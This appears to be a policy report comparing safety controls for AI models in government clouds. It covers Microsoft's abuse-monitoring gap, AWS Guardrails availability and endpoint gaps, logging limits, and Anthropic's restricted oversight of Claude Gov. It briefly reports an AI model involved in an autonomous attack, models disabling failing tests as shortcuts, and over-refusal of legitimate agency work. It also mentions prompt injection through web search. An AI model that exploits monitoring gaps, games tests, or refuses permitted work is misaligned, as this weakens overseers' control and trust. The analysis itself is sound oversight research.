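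The lag in the Top Secret cloud fell from 420 days to 35, though the figures do not all measure the same event. The 248 days for GPT-4o are counted to the date the service was authorized, and the model may have been installed earlier. By 2026 the service was already authorized, so Microsoft presumably only had to add a model. Hardware may also have shortened the lag. In December 2025, six weeks before GPT-5.2 arrived in the two classified clouds, Microsoft announced that it had installed NVIDIA's H200 chips in both.

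Microsoft released GPT-5.2 to its Secret and Top Secret clouds before Azure Government, which is less isolated. In May 2026, Microsoft's retirement schedule for Azure Government still listed GPT-5.1 as the newest model. Commercial customers had by then received both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which Microsoft released in April. Microsoft said it accelerated the classified release partly because government customers had asked for quicker access. Customer demand and Microsoft's work on delivery evidently affect when a cloud gets a model more than its isolation does.

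GPT-5.6 reached federal users through ChatGPT Enterprise before it came to Azure Government. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the models available in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP authorization. Weeks earlier, one of the models had been involved in carrying out an autonomous digital attack. Because OpenAI operates ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft operates Azure, an agency could have had the same model from two suppliers with different controls. The commercial version of Foundry also offers GPT-6 Astra, according to StorageReview, but Microsoft's September announcement for Azure Government did not include it.

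Some of the delay is Microsoft's policy. Under Microsoft's published rules as of June 2026, a model's replacement should be available commercially about 90 days before the old model retires, but in Azure Government only about 30 days before, a difference of about 60 days. The delay affects safety because the weights of a generally available model are fixed. If OpenAI trains a model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, agencies get the improvement only when they get the new version.

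Old models can also stay available longer in government. Microsoft scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo to retire commercially on 14 November 2025 and in Azure Government on 15 February 2026, 93 days later. But it planned to withdraw the original GPT-4o from Azure Government in March 2026 and keep it for some commercial deployments until October. These two cases do not suggest that Microsoft is generally slower to withdraw models from government.

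### The gap in abuse monitoring

Of the controls in Azure Government, Microsoft has most clearly acknowledged that abuse monitoring is incomplete. Its July 2025 notice, which made customers responsible for detecting misuse, repeated earlier wording. *Diff Insight Report* (2024), an automatically generated record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows the same wording before and after a December 2024 edit. The notice also appears in a copy of Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service and features in Azure Government* stored in February 2025. It was still there in a version from 13 November 2025 or later, which can be dated because it lists GPT-5.1, a model that did not exist before then.

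The uncovered period therefore lasted at least 328 days, from 20 December 2024 to 13 November 2025. If the gap began when the service launched in February 2024, as seems likely, it lasted at least 646 days. The control lag is longer still, because commercial customers already had Microsoft's prompt logging by June 2023, more than two years before the GPT-5.1 version of the page.

Microsoft was updating the table that contained the notice on abuse monitoring, which makes it less likely that the notice was outdated and made the gap look longer than it was. In February 2025 the table also listed structured outputs, which force a model to answer in a fixed format, and reservation-based purchasing as unsupported. By July Microsoft had removed both entries, and its later catalogue lists structured outputs as a feature of GPT-4o in Azure Government. The entries on batch jobs and abuse monitoring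 stayed. Microsoft was thus closing some of the gaps in features and purchasing options while the gap in monitoring remained.

The models became much more capable in the meantime. The most advanced model on the February 2025 list was GPT-4o. By July Microsoft had added o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the later version of the list included GPT-5.1. The warning about monitoring stayed the same throughout.

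Microsoft did not specify which monitoring features were missing, but the missing part was probably the slower review that looks for patterns over time. According to the same Microsoft table, none of the Azure OpenAI features then enabled in Azure Government stored customer data at rest. In the commercial cloud, human reviewers work from stored samples of prompts and outputs. If Azure Government kept no such samples, reviewers had nothing to read afterward. Automatic classification could still have worked, since a classifier can score a prompt as it passes through without storing it.

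The omission of features that store data looks more like a decision than a delay. In 2023, when government prompts still went to the commercial cloud, Microsoft recommended that agencies apply to modify content filters and data logging so that no logged data would remain there. Agencies that followed this advice were asking Microsoft to turn off part of its own monitoring. Once the service moved into Azure Government, not storing prompts became the default. Microsoft left open the possibility of enabling features that store data later, so the omission may not be permanent.

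Commercial customers can also get an exemption from prompt storage and human review, but they must qualify for it. Microsoft warns that it may then detect potential abuse less accurately. According to a copy of the documentation, Microsoft may apply stricter criteria to customers who want to turn off monitoring for some advanced models. Azure Government screens its customers too, since only US government bodies and their partners can use it. That screening confirms that a customer is eligible, but it reveals little about how individual employees, contractors or an intruder with a stolen account would use the model.

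Microsoft's report on potentially abusive users, which ranks them by their harmful requests, could have filled part of the gap for agencies, but Microsoft launched it in only a few commercial regions, including East US, Switzerland North and France Central.

By April 2026 the notice was gone from the page. Microsoft had rewritten the page as a catalogue of models and removed the whole table of differences between the commercial and government clouds, including the entries on data storage and compliance. Two limitations from that table, on batch jobs and on deploying a web app, still appeared in May in Microsoft's separate list of unsupported features. The table's deletion is therefore no evidence that Microsoft had closed the monitoring gap.

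There is also no clear sign that Microsoft moved the notice to another page. The May page does not list abuse monitoring as either supported or unsupported. It lists "guardrails & controls" as supported, and Microsoft elsewhere includes abuse monitoring in that category, but the only items the May page names there are content filters and a profanity block list. A March 2026 copy of a general Azure Government guide refers readers to the Azure OpenAI page for limitations, but a month later that page no longer had a list of them. The gap may have closed in 2026, but Microsoft has published nothing that establishes this. Agencies should get the current position from Microsoft in writing.

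### Filters that stayed on

By contrast, there is no sign that Azure Government ever had the models without content filters. Every copy of the notice from December 2024 to the GPT-5.1 version states that automated classification and filtering remained on by default there. The May 2026 list of supported features includes content filters and Azure AI Content Safety, a separate service that customers can call to check text and images.

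The contrast with abuse monitoring is unsurprising because a filter needs no stored data or human reviewer. The default setting also matters because agencies are likely to keep it unless they have a reason to change it.

However, customers in Azure Government can apply to have the filters modified, and some have good reasons. For example, a filter might block the material that a child abuse or terrorism investigator needs the model to summarize. Microsoft does not publish how many agencies have applied, how many it has approved or what settings they use. The default filters could therefore be weakened or absent in some of the deployments used for the most sensitive work, but this would be because the customer requested it, not because safety controls lagged behind capabilities.

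Commercial and government filters may also differ in version. Microsoft's lists for Azure Government include version numbers and release dates for models but not for filters. If Microsoft improved its commercial classifiers in March and made the same improvement in Azure Government in June, the public documentation would show the filters as "enabled" throughout.

### Agents and evaluation

The May 2026 list of unsupported features tells against a simple story in which capabilities arrive and controls do not. It has 12 entries, and 11 of them are things that a customer might want to do or build with:

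| Type | Unsupported in Azure Government, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Building and running applications | Azure AI Agents, fine-tuning, batch jobs, serverless endpoints, Content Understanding, Deploy Web App, the extension for the VS Code editor |
| Trying out models | Playgrounds for agents, images, real-time audio and healthcare |
| Checking models | Azure OpenAI Evaluation |

Some of these missing features may even have made the government version safer. Azure Government did not offer fine-tuning, which trains a model further on the customer's own examples and can weaken its refusals. But Chappell told DefenseScoop in 2024 that users in the Top Secret cloud would be able to fine-tune GPT-4. Agents use tools and take several steps by themselves, so a mistake can lead to a wrong action rather than just wrong text. While Azure Government lacked agents, it did not need tools to supervise them.

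Azure OpenAI Evaluation is the exception in the list, but an agency without it would lose little in safety because the tool has no metrics for harmful content. Foundry Evaluations, a different product, matters more. Microsoft's *Foundry Agent Service is GA* (2026) announced on 16 March that the current version of the Agent Service and Foundry Evaluations were generally available to commercial customers.

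Foundry Evaluations runs an agent on test questions supplied by a developer. A model then scores the answers on measures the developer chooses, such as how well the agent kept to its task. Ready-made evaluators cover safety and quality, and customers can write their own. After launch, the service can also run the chosen evaluators on a sample of live traffic and alert the customer if, say, a safety score crosses a threshold. An agency without Microsoft's full abuse monitoring could use this as a partial substitute, although it measures the agent's behavior and may not identify a user who is misusing the agent.

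Commercial customers got these tools early. In May 2025, *Introducing Built-in AgentOps Tools in Azure AI Foundry Agent Service* (sonalimalik, 2025) announced a public preview of evaluation, monitoring and tracing, which records each step an agent takes, for an earlier version of the Agent Service. In July 2026, Microsoft released hosted agents, which run a customer's agent code on Microsoft's machines, and made tracing and evaluation for them generally available in the same announcement. Microsoft (2026) described trust there as "a platform priority, not a developer responsibility", which is nearly the opposite of how it had divided responsibility for misuse in Azure Government.

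Azure Government received the Agent Service on 9 September 2026, but it is unclear whether evaluation tools came with it. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) promised "operational visibility" and referred to oversight capabilities, but did not name any evaluation tool. The announcement was short and may have omitted an existing feature, and Microsoft may have added evaluation to the government cloud between May and September. Still, Microsoft had emphasized evaluation in both commercial announcements, so the omission in September gives an agency some reason to check before deploying agents. If the tools were absent, the gap in evaluation for agents began on 9 September.

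Azure Government already had some of the supporting tools. The May list includes tracing in preview, so the cloud had at least a basic form of it before it had agents. Microsoft says Azure Monitor, which would send an alert about a falling safety score, has the same features in both clouds. An agency could therefore record what its agents do and build its own checks on the records, but this would take more work than turning on a finished product.

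| Control | Commercial availability | Azure Government | Control lag | Uncovered period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filters | By June 2023 | On by default, by December 2024 at the latest | Unknown | None found |
| Full abuse monitoring | By June 2023 | Incomplete until at least November 2025 | Over two years | At least 328 days |
| Tracing | Preview for agents in May 2025 | Preview by May 2026 | About a year at most | None found |
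| Evaluation of agents | Preview in May 2025, full release in March 2026 | Not mentioned at the launch of agents in September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

### GPT-5.2 on classified networks

The fastest release in this record was to the clouds with the least public information. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability* (2026) presented the model as suited to planning, analysis and decision support for defense and national security customers. Its closing section, "Looking Ahead", included improving "observability, safety guardrails, and security posture for classified deployments" in a list of further work.

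This wording does not imply that the guardrails were missing. Microsoft used the same verb for the clouds' security, which a cloud authorized for Top Secret data clearly already has, so the guardrails may have existed already too. In April 2025, Phillips listed content safety among Microsoft's AI services and wrote that all the services were available and authorized in the Secret and Top Secret clouds. An agency there could presumably use a filter in its own applications. There is no public information on whether Microsoft also applies filters to GPT-5.2 by default, as it does in Azure Government.

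The announcement does show that Microsoft considered its safety guardrails and observability for classified use worth improving, and that it released the model without waiting for that work. It gave a date for the model but not for the improvements. Most software companies work this way, and an imperfect guardrail doesn't have to be a reason to withhold a useful model from cleared staff. But the customers' requests had sped up the model's release, and Microsoft did not mention any similar pressure to speed up the controls.

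There has been little public follow-up. Between January and 9 September 2026, Microsoft posted only one other item about the classified clouds on its government cloud blog. That item, from March, covered confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a program is working on it. This improves security but does not help anyone notice misuse by an authorized user. Microsoft could have delivered better guardrails without announcing them on a blog, and customers with clearances may know more.

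Microsoft's feature lists for Azure Government do not cover the Secret and Top Secret clouds, and the company tells customers to ask their account team about those. There may be sound security reasons for this, since a public list of missing defences would help an attacker. But without such a list, outsiders cannot calculate a control lag for GPT-5.2 in these clouds, or tell whether a given control is late, omitted or running normally.

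Monitoring is the control we can infer the most about. Microsoft said in its January 2025 Top Secret announcement that prompts and outputs stay inside that cloud, so only the agency or Microsoft staff with the right clearances can review them. Azure Government is a less demanding setting and Microsoft can connect to it, yet Microsoft left part of the monitoring there to its customers. Microsoft probably does no more than that in an air-gapped cloud, unless the agencies asked it to.

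## Amazon Bedrock and its Guardrails in AWS GovCloud

Amazon sells models from many laboratories through Bedrock, which it offers to the US government in GovCloud, its isolated regions for sensitive but unclassified work. Bedrock's main safety tool is a set of filters called Guardrails. Customers must set up Guardrails before it filters anything, whereas Azure's filters are on by default. Amazon has announced approval dates for both Guardrails and many of the models, so the control lag can be calculated properly, which is mostly not possible for Microsoft.

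### What Guardrails does

A customer creates a guardrail by choosing a set of rules, and its applications specify that guardrail in their requests to a model. Bedrock checks the prompt against the rules before passing it to the model, and checks the model's answer before the user sees it.

AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock is generally available* (2024) describes four kinds of rules. Customers can name topics to refuse, so a tax agency might bar its chatbot from giving investment advice. They can set thresholds for harmful material such as hate, violence and criminal misconduct, and for "prompt attacks", which try to make a model ignore its instructions. They can list words to block. They can reject prompts that contain personal information, or remove confidential details from answers. Amazon later added contextual grounding checks, which compare an answer with a source text, and Automated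 Reasoning checks, which AWS says use mathematics and logic to prevent factual errors.

An agency that never sets up Guardrails still has the refusals that the laboratory trained into the model and whatever abuse detection Amazon runs. In a large agency, some teams will probably forget to set up Guardrails. According to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, administrators have been able to require that requests use a particular guardrail since March 2025, and to share one guardrail across an organization's accounts since November 2025. A central security office can therefore impose the same filters on every team, provided that the model accepts guardrails.

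Amazon previewed Guardrails in November 2023 (AWS, *Safeguard generative AI applications with Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock (Preview)*, 2023) and released it commercially on 23 April 2024. At first it supported only English and ran only in the Northern Virginia and Oregon regions. The control lag for GovCloud starts from the April date.

### Approval in two stages

AWS opened Bedrock in GovCloud on 21 December 2023, 84 days after the service's commercial launch (AWS, 2023). Guardrails remained in preview for the next 124 days, so neither GovCloud nor commercial customers had a finished version during that time.

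In GovCloud, Bedrock received approval on 1 August 2024 at FedRAMP High, the level now called Class D. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock achieves FedRAMP High authorization* (2024) did not name the models covered. Amazon's own Titan models are the most likely candidates, because they appear in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models*, a later list of authorized models, and the approvals Amazon announced over the next two years were for other companies' models. Three of the four Titan models listed are embedding models, which turn text or images into numbers for search and do not write answers. The fourth generates images, but Amazon released it five days after the approval.

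Guardrails does not work with those embedding models. If they were the only models Amazon had approved, an agency that waited for authorization had no chatbot for Guardrails to filter in the following months. However, the list may omit an older Titan model that generated text and has since been retired.

The main approval, at FedRAMP High and the Pentagon's IL4 and IL5, came on 23 May 2025. It covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, two versions of Meta's Llama 3, and four Bedrock features: Guardrails, Model Evaluation, Agents and Knowledge Bases (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval*, 2025).

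Most of these were technically available in GovCloud much earlier. Llama 3 became available on 1 August 2024. On 30 September, AWS added Model Evaluation, which scores models on measures such as accuracy and toxicity (AWS, 2024). The two Claude models followed on 31 October, according to AWS's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku models are now available* (2024).

The public record doesn't show when Guardrails arrived in GovCloud. Amazon's document history dates its arrival in Canada, London, São Paulo, Jakarta and Melbourne, but has no entry for GovCloud. It must have arrived after its commercial release in April 2024 and presumably before its approval in May 2025. It runs there now, since AWS's *Supported Regions for cross-Region guardrail inference* includes a profile for GovCloud.

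| Product | Commercial release | Available in GovCloud | Approved in GovCloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Evaluation | 29 November 2023 (first offered) | 30 September 2024 | 23 May 2025 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13 March 2024 | 31 October 2024 | 23 May 2025 |
| Guardrails | 23 April 2024 | Unknown, probably by 23 May 2025 | 23 May 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 31 October 2024 | 23 May 2025 |

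### A 395-day lag and no uncovered period

The control lag for Guardrails, measured to approval, was 395 days, and the capability lag for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 337 days. Guardrails went on commercial sale 58 days before the model, so the uncovered period was 395 − 337 − 58 = 0 days. An agency that waited for approval received both on the same day and so never used the model without access to Guardrails.

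The result is different for customers who did not need to wait for the joint approval. GovCloud also serves companies in regulated industries, and some of them could have used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as soon as it became available, 204 days before that approval. They would have been without Guardrails for between zero and 204 days, depending on when Guardrails arrived. For Llama 3, the upper limit is 295 days. The exact date is known for Model Evaluation, which reached GovCloud 31 days before Claude 3.5 Sonnet but 60 days after Llama 3.

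Joint approval avoided a gap by delaying the model's approval. If Claude had been approved on the day it became available and Guardrails had still not been approved until May, agencies would have had the model for 204 days without an approved filter. Speeding up Guardrails would have been better, and authorization probably caused part of its delay. Under Amazon's current scope policy, Bedrock's approval would normally have covered Guardrails too, yet Amazon announced the approval of Guardrails 295 days after Bedrock's. Either Amazon had excluded Guardrails until then or its policy was different at the time.

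An uncovered period of zero also doesn't show that agencies used the filters, only that they could have. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) presents Guardrails as a feature that helps customers "implement customized safeguards". Neither Anthropic nor Amazon publishes how many agencies have done so, or how strict their settings are.

### Newer models arrive sooner

Once Guardrails was approved, new Claude models could enter GovCloud without creating this kind of gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came next, and AWS's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2025) announced its availability and approval together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed in November 2025, according to AWS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), about six weeks after its commercial release.

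The pace increased again in 2026. AWS (2026) reported in its newsletter for the second half of June that Claude Opus 4.8 was available in GovCloud. AWSInsider's *AWS Release Radar* (2026) covered the arrival of Claude Sonnet 5 on 23 July and mentioned Guardrails among the features that came with it. Claude Fable 5.1 arrived on 1 September. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available* (2026), it is less likely than its predecessors to take shortcuts such as disabling a failing test. Improvements of this kind become available at the same time as the model.

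In April 2026, AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced two more model families in GovCloud, both with weights that anyone can download. AWS (2026) added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 3 June, only two days after commercial customers received it, as AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026) shows. On 25 June, AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 approval for all three groups. GovCloud was even the first Amazon region to offer GPT-5.4 and the largest of the approved Nemotron models in Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant.

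| Model | Commercial release on Bedrock | Available in GovCloud | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 31 October 2024 | 133 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 136 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 or 29 September 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 42 or 46 days |
| GPT OSS | 5 August 2025 | April 2026 | 239 to 268 days |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 June 2026 | 3 June 2026 | 2 days |
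| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13 July 2026 | August 2026 | 19 to 49 days |

Each lag runs from the model's release on Bedrock, which can come later than the laboratory's own release, to its availability in GovCloud. Approval can take longer. GPT-5.4 was approved 22 days after it reached GovCloud, and Amazon announced Opus 4.8 as available in a newsletter that listed other models as approved.

### The Mantle endpoint

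According to Amazon's announcements, the OpenAI and NVIDIA models run on Mantle, a newer inference engine (the software that runs models and returns their answers). AI Radar's *Claude Sonnet 5 is now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a machine-written summary, states that Guardrails does not work on the "mantle endpoint". AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* confirms this, excluding the endpoint without exception.

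Bedrock has two endpoints, the addresses to which applications send requests, called bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle. Only bedrock-runtime offers Guardrails. The engine is not the obstacle, because AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* explains that both endpoints use the Mantle engine. The bedrock-mantle endpoint has some features of its own, including web search and long-running background jobs. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* shows the same differences in a table and does not distinguish between commercial regions and GovCloud.

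The endpoint limit is therefore the same everywhere. Whether government users are worse off depends on which endpoints Amazon provides for each model in GovCloud:

| Model | GovCloud endpoints | Guardrails in GovCloud requests | Guardrails in commercial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Both | Yes, on bedrock-runtime | Yes, on bedrock-runtime |
| GPT OSS and Nemotron | Both | Yes, on bedrock-runtime | Yes, on bedrock-runtime |
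| GPT-5.4 | bedrock-mantle | No | No |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | bedrock-mantle | No | Yes, on bedrock-runtime |

AWS's *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock* says GovCloud customers can use either endpoint for these models, and that bedrock-runtime gives access to Guardrails. An agency therefore has the filters if its developers choose bedrock-runtime.

GPT-5.4 lacks Guardrails in commercial regions too, because Amazon offers it only on bedrock-mantle (AWS, *GPT-5.4*). Commercial customers have had the model without the integrated filters since 1 June 2026, and GovCloud customers since 3 June. The model arrived before the control, but the cause is Amazon's general release schedule, which has nothing to do with government.

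GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, is the one clear case of a gap specific to GovCloud. In commercial regions, customers can call it through the bedrock-runtime endpoint and attach a guardrail, but only with Converse, Amazon's own request format. AWS's *GPT-5.6 Terra* lists the two GovCloud regions only under a different endpoint, bedrock-mantle. Amazon's launch notice, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), also directed customers to bedrock-mantle. In August 2026 AWS began recommending bedrock-runtime for new applications, but agencies that want to use Terra in GovCloud cannot follow that recommendation.

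The most likely reason is that Amazon had not yet done the work for Terra. GovCloud's isolation does not seem to explain the gap. AWS's *Regional availability by endpoints* lists bedrock-runtime in every region that has Bedrock, including GovCloud. In commercial regions, Terra runs on that endpoint only when Amazon can route requests between regions, and Amazon already did this within GovCloud for Claude Sonnet 4.5. FedRAMP is also an unlikely cause, since Guardrails has been approved since 2025. The model card is undated, but its advice to prefer bedrock-runtime places it in mid-August 2026 or later, and Amazon may have closed the gap since.

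Meanwhile, in September 2026, AWS added web search to GovCloud for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Terra and the smaller Luna (AWS, 2026). Web pages can contain hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, and Guardrails can filter such prompt attacks. Amazon reduces the risk somewhat by serving results from an index that it maintains, and administrators can turn web search off. But agencies could not attach a guardrail to at least two of the models that received web search.

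### Checking prompts separately

An agency can still use Guardrails with these models by calling it separately. Since July 2024 Amazon has offered ApplyGuardrail, an operation that checks any text an application sends it and works with any model. The application first submits the user's prompt to ApplyGuardrail. If the prompt passes, the application sends it to GPT-5.6 Terra, then submits the answer for a second check before showing it to the user. Amazon's page on how Bedrock differs in GovCloud mentions no restriction on using ApplyGuardrail this way.

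The filters are the same, so for ordinary questions and answers a careful developer can close most of the gap. But every application has to include the extra steps, and a single mistake can leave them out. Administrators can require a guardrail only on requests that can carry one, so they presumably cannot force an application to make a separate call. Web search is harder to cover because Amazon runs the search while handling the request. The application may see only the question and the final answer, with no chance to check the pages before the model reads them.

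When a request includes a guardrail for a model that does not support it, Bedrock returns an error. The same request succeeds without the guardrail, so a developer with a deadline may well delete it and add no other filter.

Logging has a similar gap, since Amazon lists Bedrock's invocation logs, which can record prompts and answers, for Terra on bedrock-runtime but not on bedrock-mantle. CloudTrail, Amazon's record of account activity, should still show that someone made a call. An answer to *Bedrock Mantle endpoint activity missing from CloudWatch model invocation logs* on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question forum, recommends that customers add logging to their own applications. It also suggests switching to Converse, which would not help with GPT-5.4.

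Amazon's own abuse detection probably operates on both endpoints, though this is less certain. The Terra model card lists it for bedrock-runtime and omits it for bedrock-mantle, but does not mark it as unsupported there. AI Radar lists it among the features of bedrock-mantle for Claude Sonnet 5, and Amazon's general policy is to keep flagged traffic for most OpenAI models.

### Newer Guardrails features

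Approval of Guardrails in May 2025 did not guarantee that GovCloud would receive each later improvement, but Amazon has released some features everywhere at once. In April 2025, it let customers choose whether a rule applies to prompts, answers or both, and whether to block personal information or mask it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) announced these options for every region with Guardrails. If GovCloud had Guardrails by then, it received these options without a lag.

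AWS released other features region by region. Its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) listed the regions where filters for harmful images were available, starting with Northern Virginia and Oregon. Automated Reasoning checks became generally available on 5 August 2025, but Amazon's document history still listed no GovCloud release 384 days later, on 24 August 2026.

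The lack of an entry for Automated Reasoning in GovCloud is weak evidence that it is unavailable there, because the same document never recorded the arrival of Guardrails, which is plainly in GovCloud. The document does record other GovCloud releases, though. Intelligent prompt routing, which chooses a model for each request, reached GovCloud 72 days after its general release, and a tool for extracting data from documents took 175 days. Automated Reasoning may have arrived without an entry or may still be missing, so its control lag is unknown. An agency that wants it should test whether it can create an Automated Reasoning check in its own GovCloud account.

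The missing date matters more for checking answers than for blocking misuse. An agency that answers questions about benefit rules could use Automated Reasoning to catch a wrong statement about who qualifies. Automated Reasoning would do much less to block a request for help with a cyberattack, which the older content filters are meant to catch.

### Zero operator access

Amazon advertises Mantle's "zero operator access" as a privacy feature. AWS's *Artificial Intelligence* defines it as a design that removes "any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data". This is stronger than a rule against looking at prompts, because even an employee willing to break the rule should have no way to access them. Both endpoints have this protection, so an agency can get it without giving up Guardrails. When Claude Opus 4.8 came to GovCloud, AWS (2026) mentioned zero operator access alongside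 the region's isolation.

Government customers have good reasons to want their prompts kept private from Amazon, since a prompt can reveal whom an agency is investigating or which weakness it has found in its own network. But the same privacy prevents an Amazon employee who suspects misuse from opening a live conversation to check, even when someone has stolen an official's account.

Some provider monitoring is still possible, including automatic classifiers and staff review of stored traffic. Staff review is compatible with the promise of zero operator access only if that promise covers the running model and not the stored copies. Amazon stores all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, its most capable Anthropic models, so that it can be reviewed later, which takes away some privacy. An agency exempt from that storage would regain that privacy, but its traffic could not be reviewed later.

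Zero operator access is easiest to defend when the agency does its own monitoring. The agency can do this with Claude on bedrock-runtime by attaching a guardrail, turning on invocation logs and assigning someone to read them. With GPT-5.4, Amazon's staff cannot watch the live traffic and the agency has no built-in record of it. Unless the agency's developers have added their own logging, investigators might later be able to tell that an employee used the model, but not what the employee asked it to do.

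## Anthropic's Claude Gov in classified systems

The Claude models in Amazon's GovCloud are the same ones commercial customers use. For classified work, Anthropic trains separate versions called Claude Gov. It announced them in June 2025, about three months after the Pentagon began using them, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

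That order comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon that began as a dispute over two contract restrictions. The suit produced sworn statements about what a laboratory can still see and do once its model is running on a classified network, a subject vendors and agencies seldom discuss in public.

### Models that refuse less

Anthropic said it built Claude Gov based on feedback from national security customers, and that only people working in classified environments could use it. The company listed several improvements, including a better understanding of intelligence documents, important languages and dialects, and cybersecurity data. The change most relevant to safety is that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

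Commercial versions of Claude may refuse to work with classified material because of their ordinary guardrails, as Anthropic later explained to an appeals court in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). This makes some sense on a public service, where a person who pastes in a document marked Secret may well be handling a leak, but intelligence analysts have to read such documents for their job. Refusals have also hindered unclassified work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial Claude model that refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

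Anthropic also said that Claude Gov had gone through "the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". The announcement includes no test results or link to a separate evaluation, so outsiders cannot use it to check what the testing found. Two models can score differently on the same tests, and the laboratory decides which scores are good enough.

It is also unclear how narrow the change is. Training a model to stop refusing material because it is marked classified might not affect its refusals of requests about nerve agents. It might also make the model more compliant in general, or more compliant whenever a prompt looks official. Anthropic could test this by giving Claude Gov and its commercial counterpart the same dangerous requests, with and without a classification marking, and comparing the refusal rates. If it used invented documents, it could publish the results without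 revealing secrets.

Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for operational use, it and the cloud providers run security tests and independent evaluations. Testers write prompts that mimic real tasks and compare the answers with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work. The testing examines model behaviour more closely than FedRAMP requires, but the court's description suggests that testers mainly check whether the model does its job. It is unclear whether they also check how readily it helps a user do something prohibited.

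### Exceptions to the usage policy

Anthropic's usage policy lists what customers may not do with Claude. In mid-2024, Anthropic announced exceptions that let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity. All other restrictions stayed in place. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a category in Anthropic's policy for matching safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities.

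The terms later became looser. By January 2026, the policy for the companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than the commercial one:

| Use | Exceptions announced in mid-2024 | Pentagon terms by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of foreign intelligence | Allowed | Allowed |
| Intelligence collection | Not among the announced exceptions | Some kinds allowed |
| Cyber operations | Malicious operations banned | Offensive operations allowed |
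| Weapons | Design and use banned | Lethal autonomous warfare banned, other uses unclear |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Not among the announced exceptions | Banned |

The two columns may describe different customers, so the table may not show one contract changing over time. Still, the Pentagon could do things with Claude in 2026 that Anthropic's first announcement did not mention or imply. In February 2026, Anthropic listed cyber operations and operational planning among the military's uses of Claude.

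Few details of these exceptions are public. The 2024 announcement did not name the agencies or reproduce the contract language, and the court summarized the 2026 terms in a sentence or two. It is therefore unclear which kinds of intelligence collection Anthropic allows or how much surveillance it counts as "mass" surveillance. The court's summary also omits the restriction to Level 2 models, so it is unclear whether Anthropic kept that restriction as its models became more capable.

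### What Anthropic can see and change

The California court describes three layers of protection on commercial Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to follow its usage policy.

Only part of this carries over to a classified network. Claude Gov keeps the training, in a form Anthropic has adapted. In place of the real-time safeguards, it has a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy still applies as a contract, but Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

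In its appeal, Anthropic said that its influence over a model ends before operational use begins. After it hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot read prompts, log in, alter the model or shut it down. It also cannot operate or view any classifiers or probes (software that reads a model's internal activity). The model is static, so Anthropic cannot quietly update it. It has to train a complete replacement, and the government then tests the replacement and decides whether to install it. Anthropic engineers with security clearances may sometimes work on a model inside a government system, but only if the Pentagon lets them in and supervises them.

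Anthropic had an interest in appearing unable to interfere, but the government had just as strong an interest in proving otherwise, and it failed to do so in the California case. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told the court on 17 March that Anthropic's leaders would be reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. The government eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern", and the court treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed. In the appeals case, Michael listed ways he said Anthropic could still affect a model after delivery, which Anthropic denies. On balance, Anthropic's account of the existing arrangements is probably accurate.

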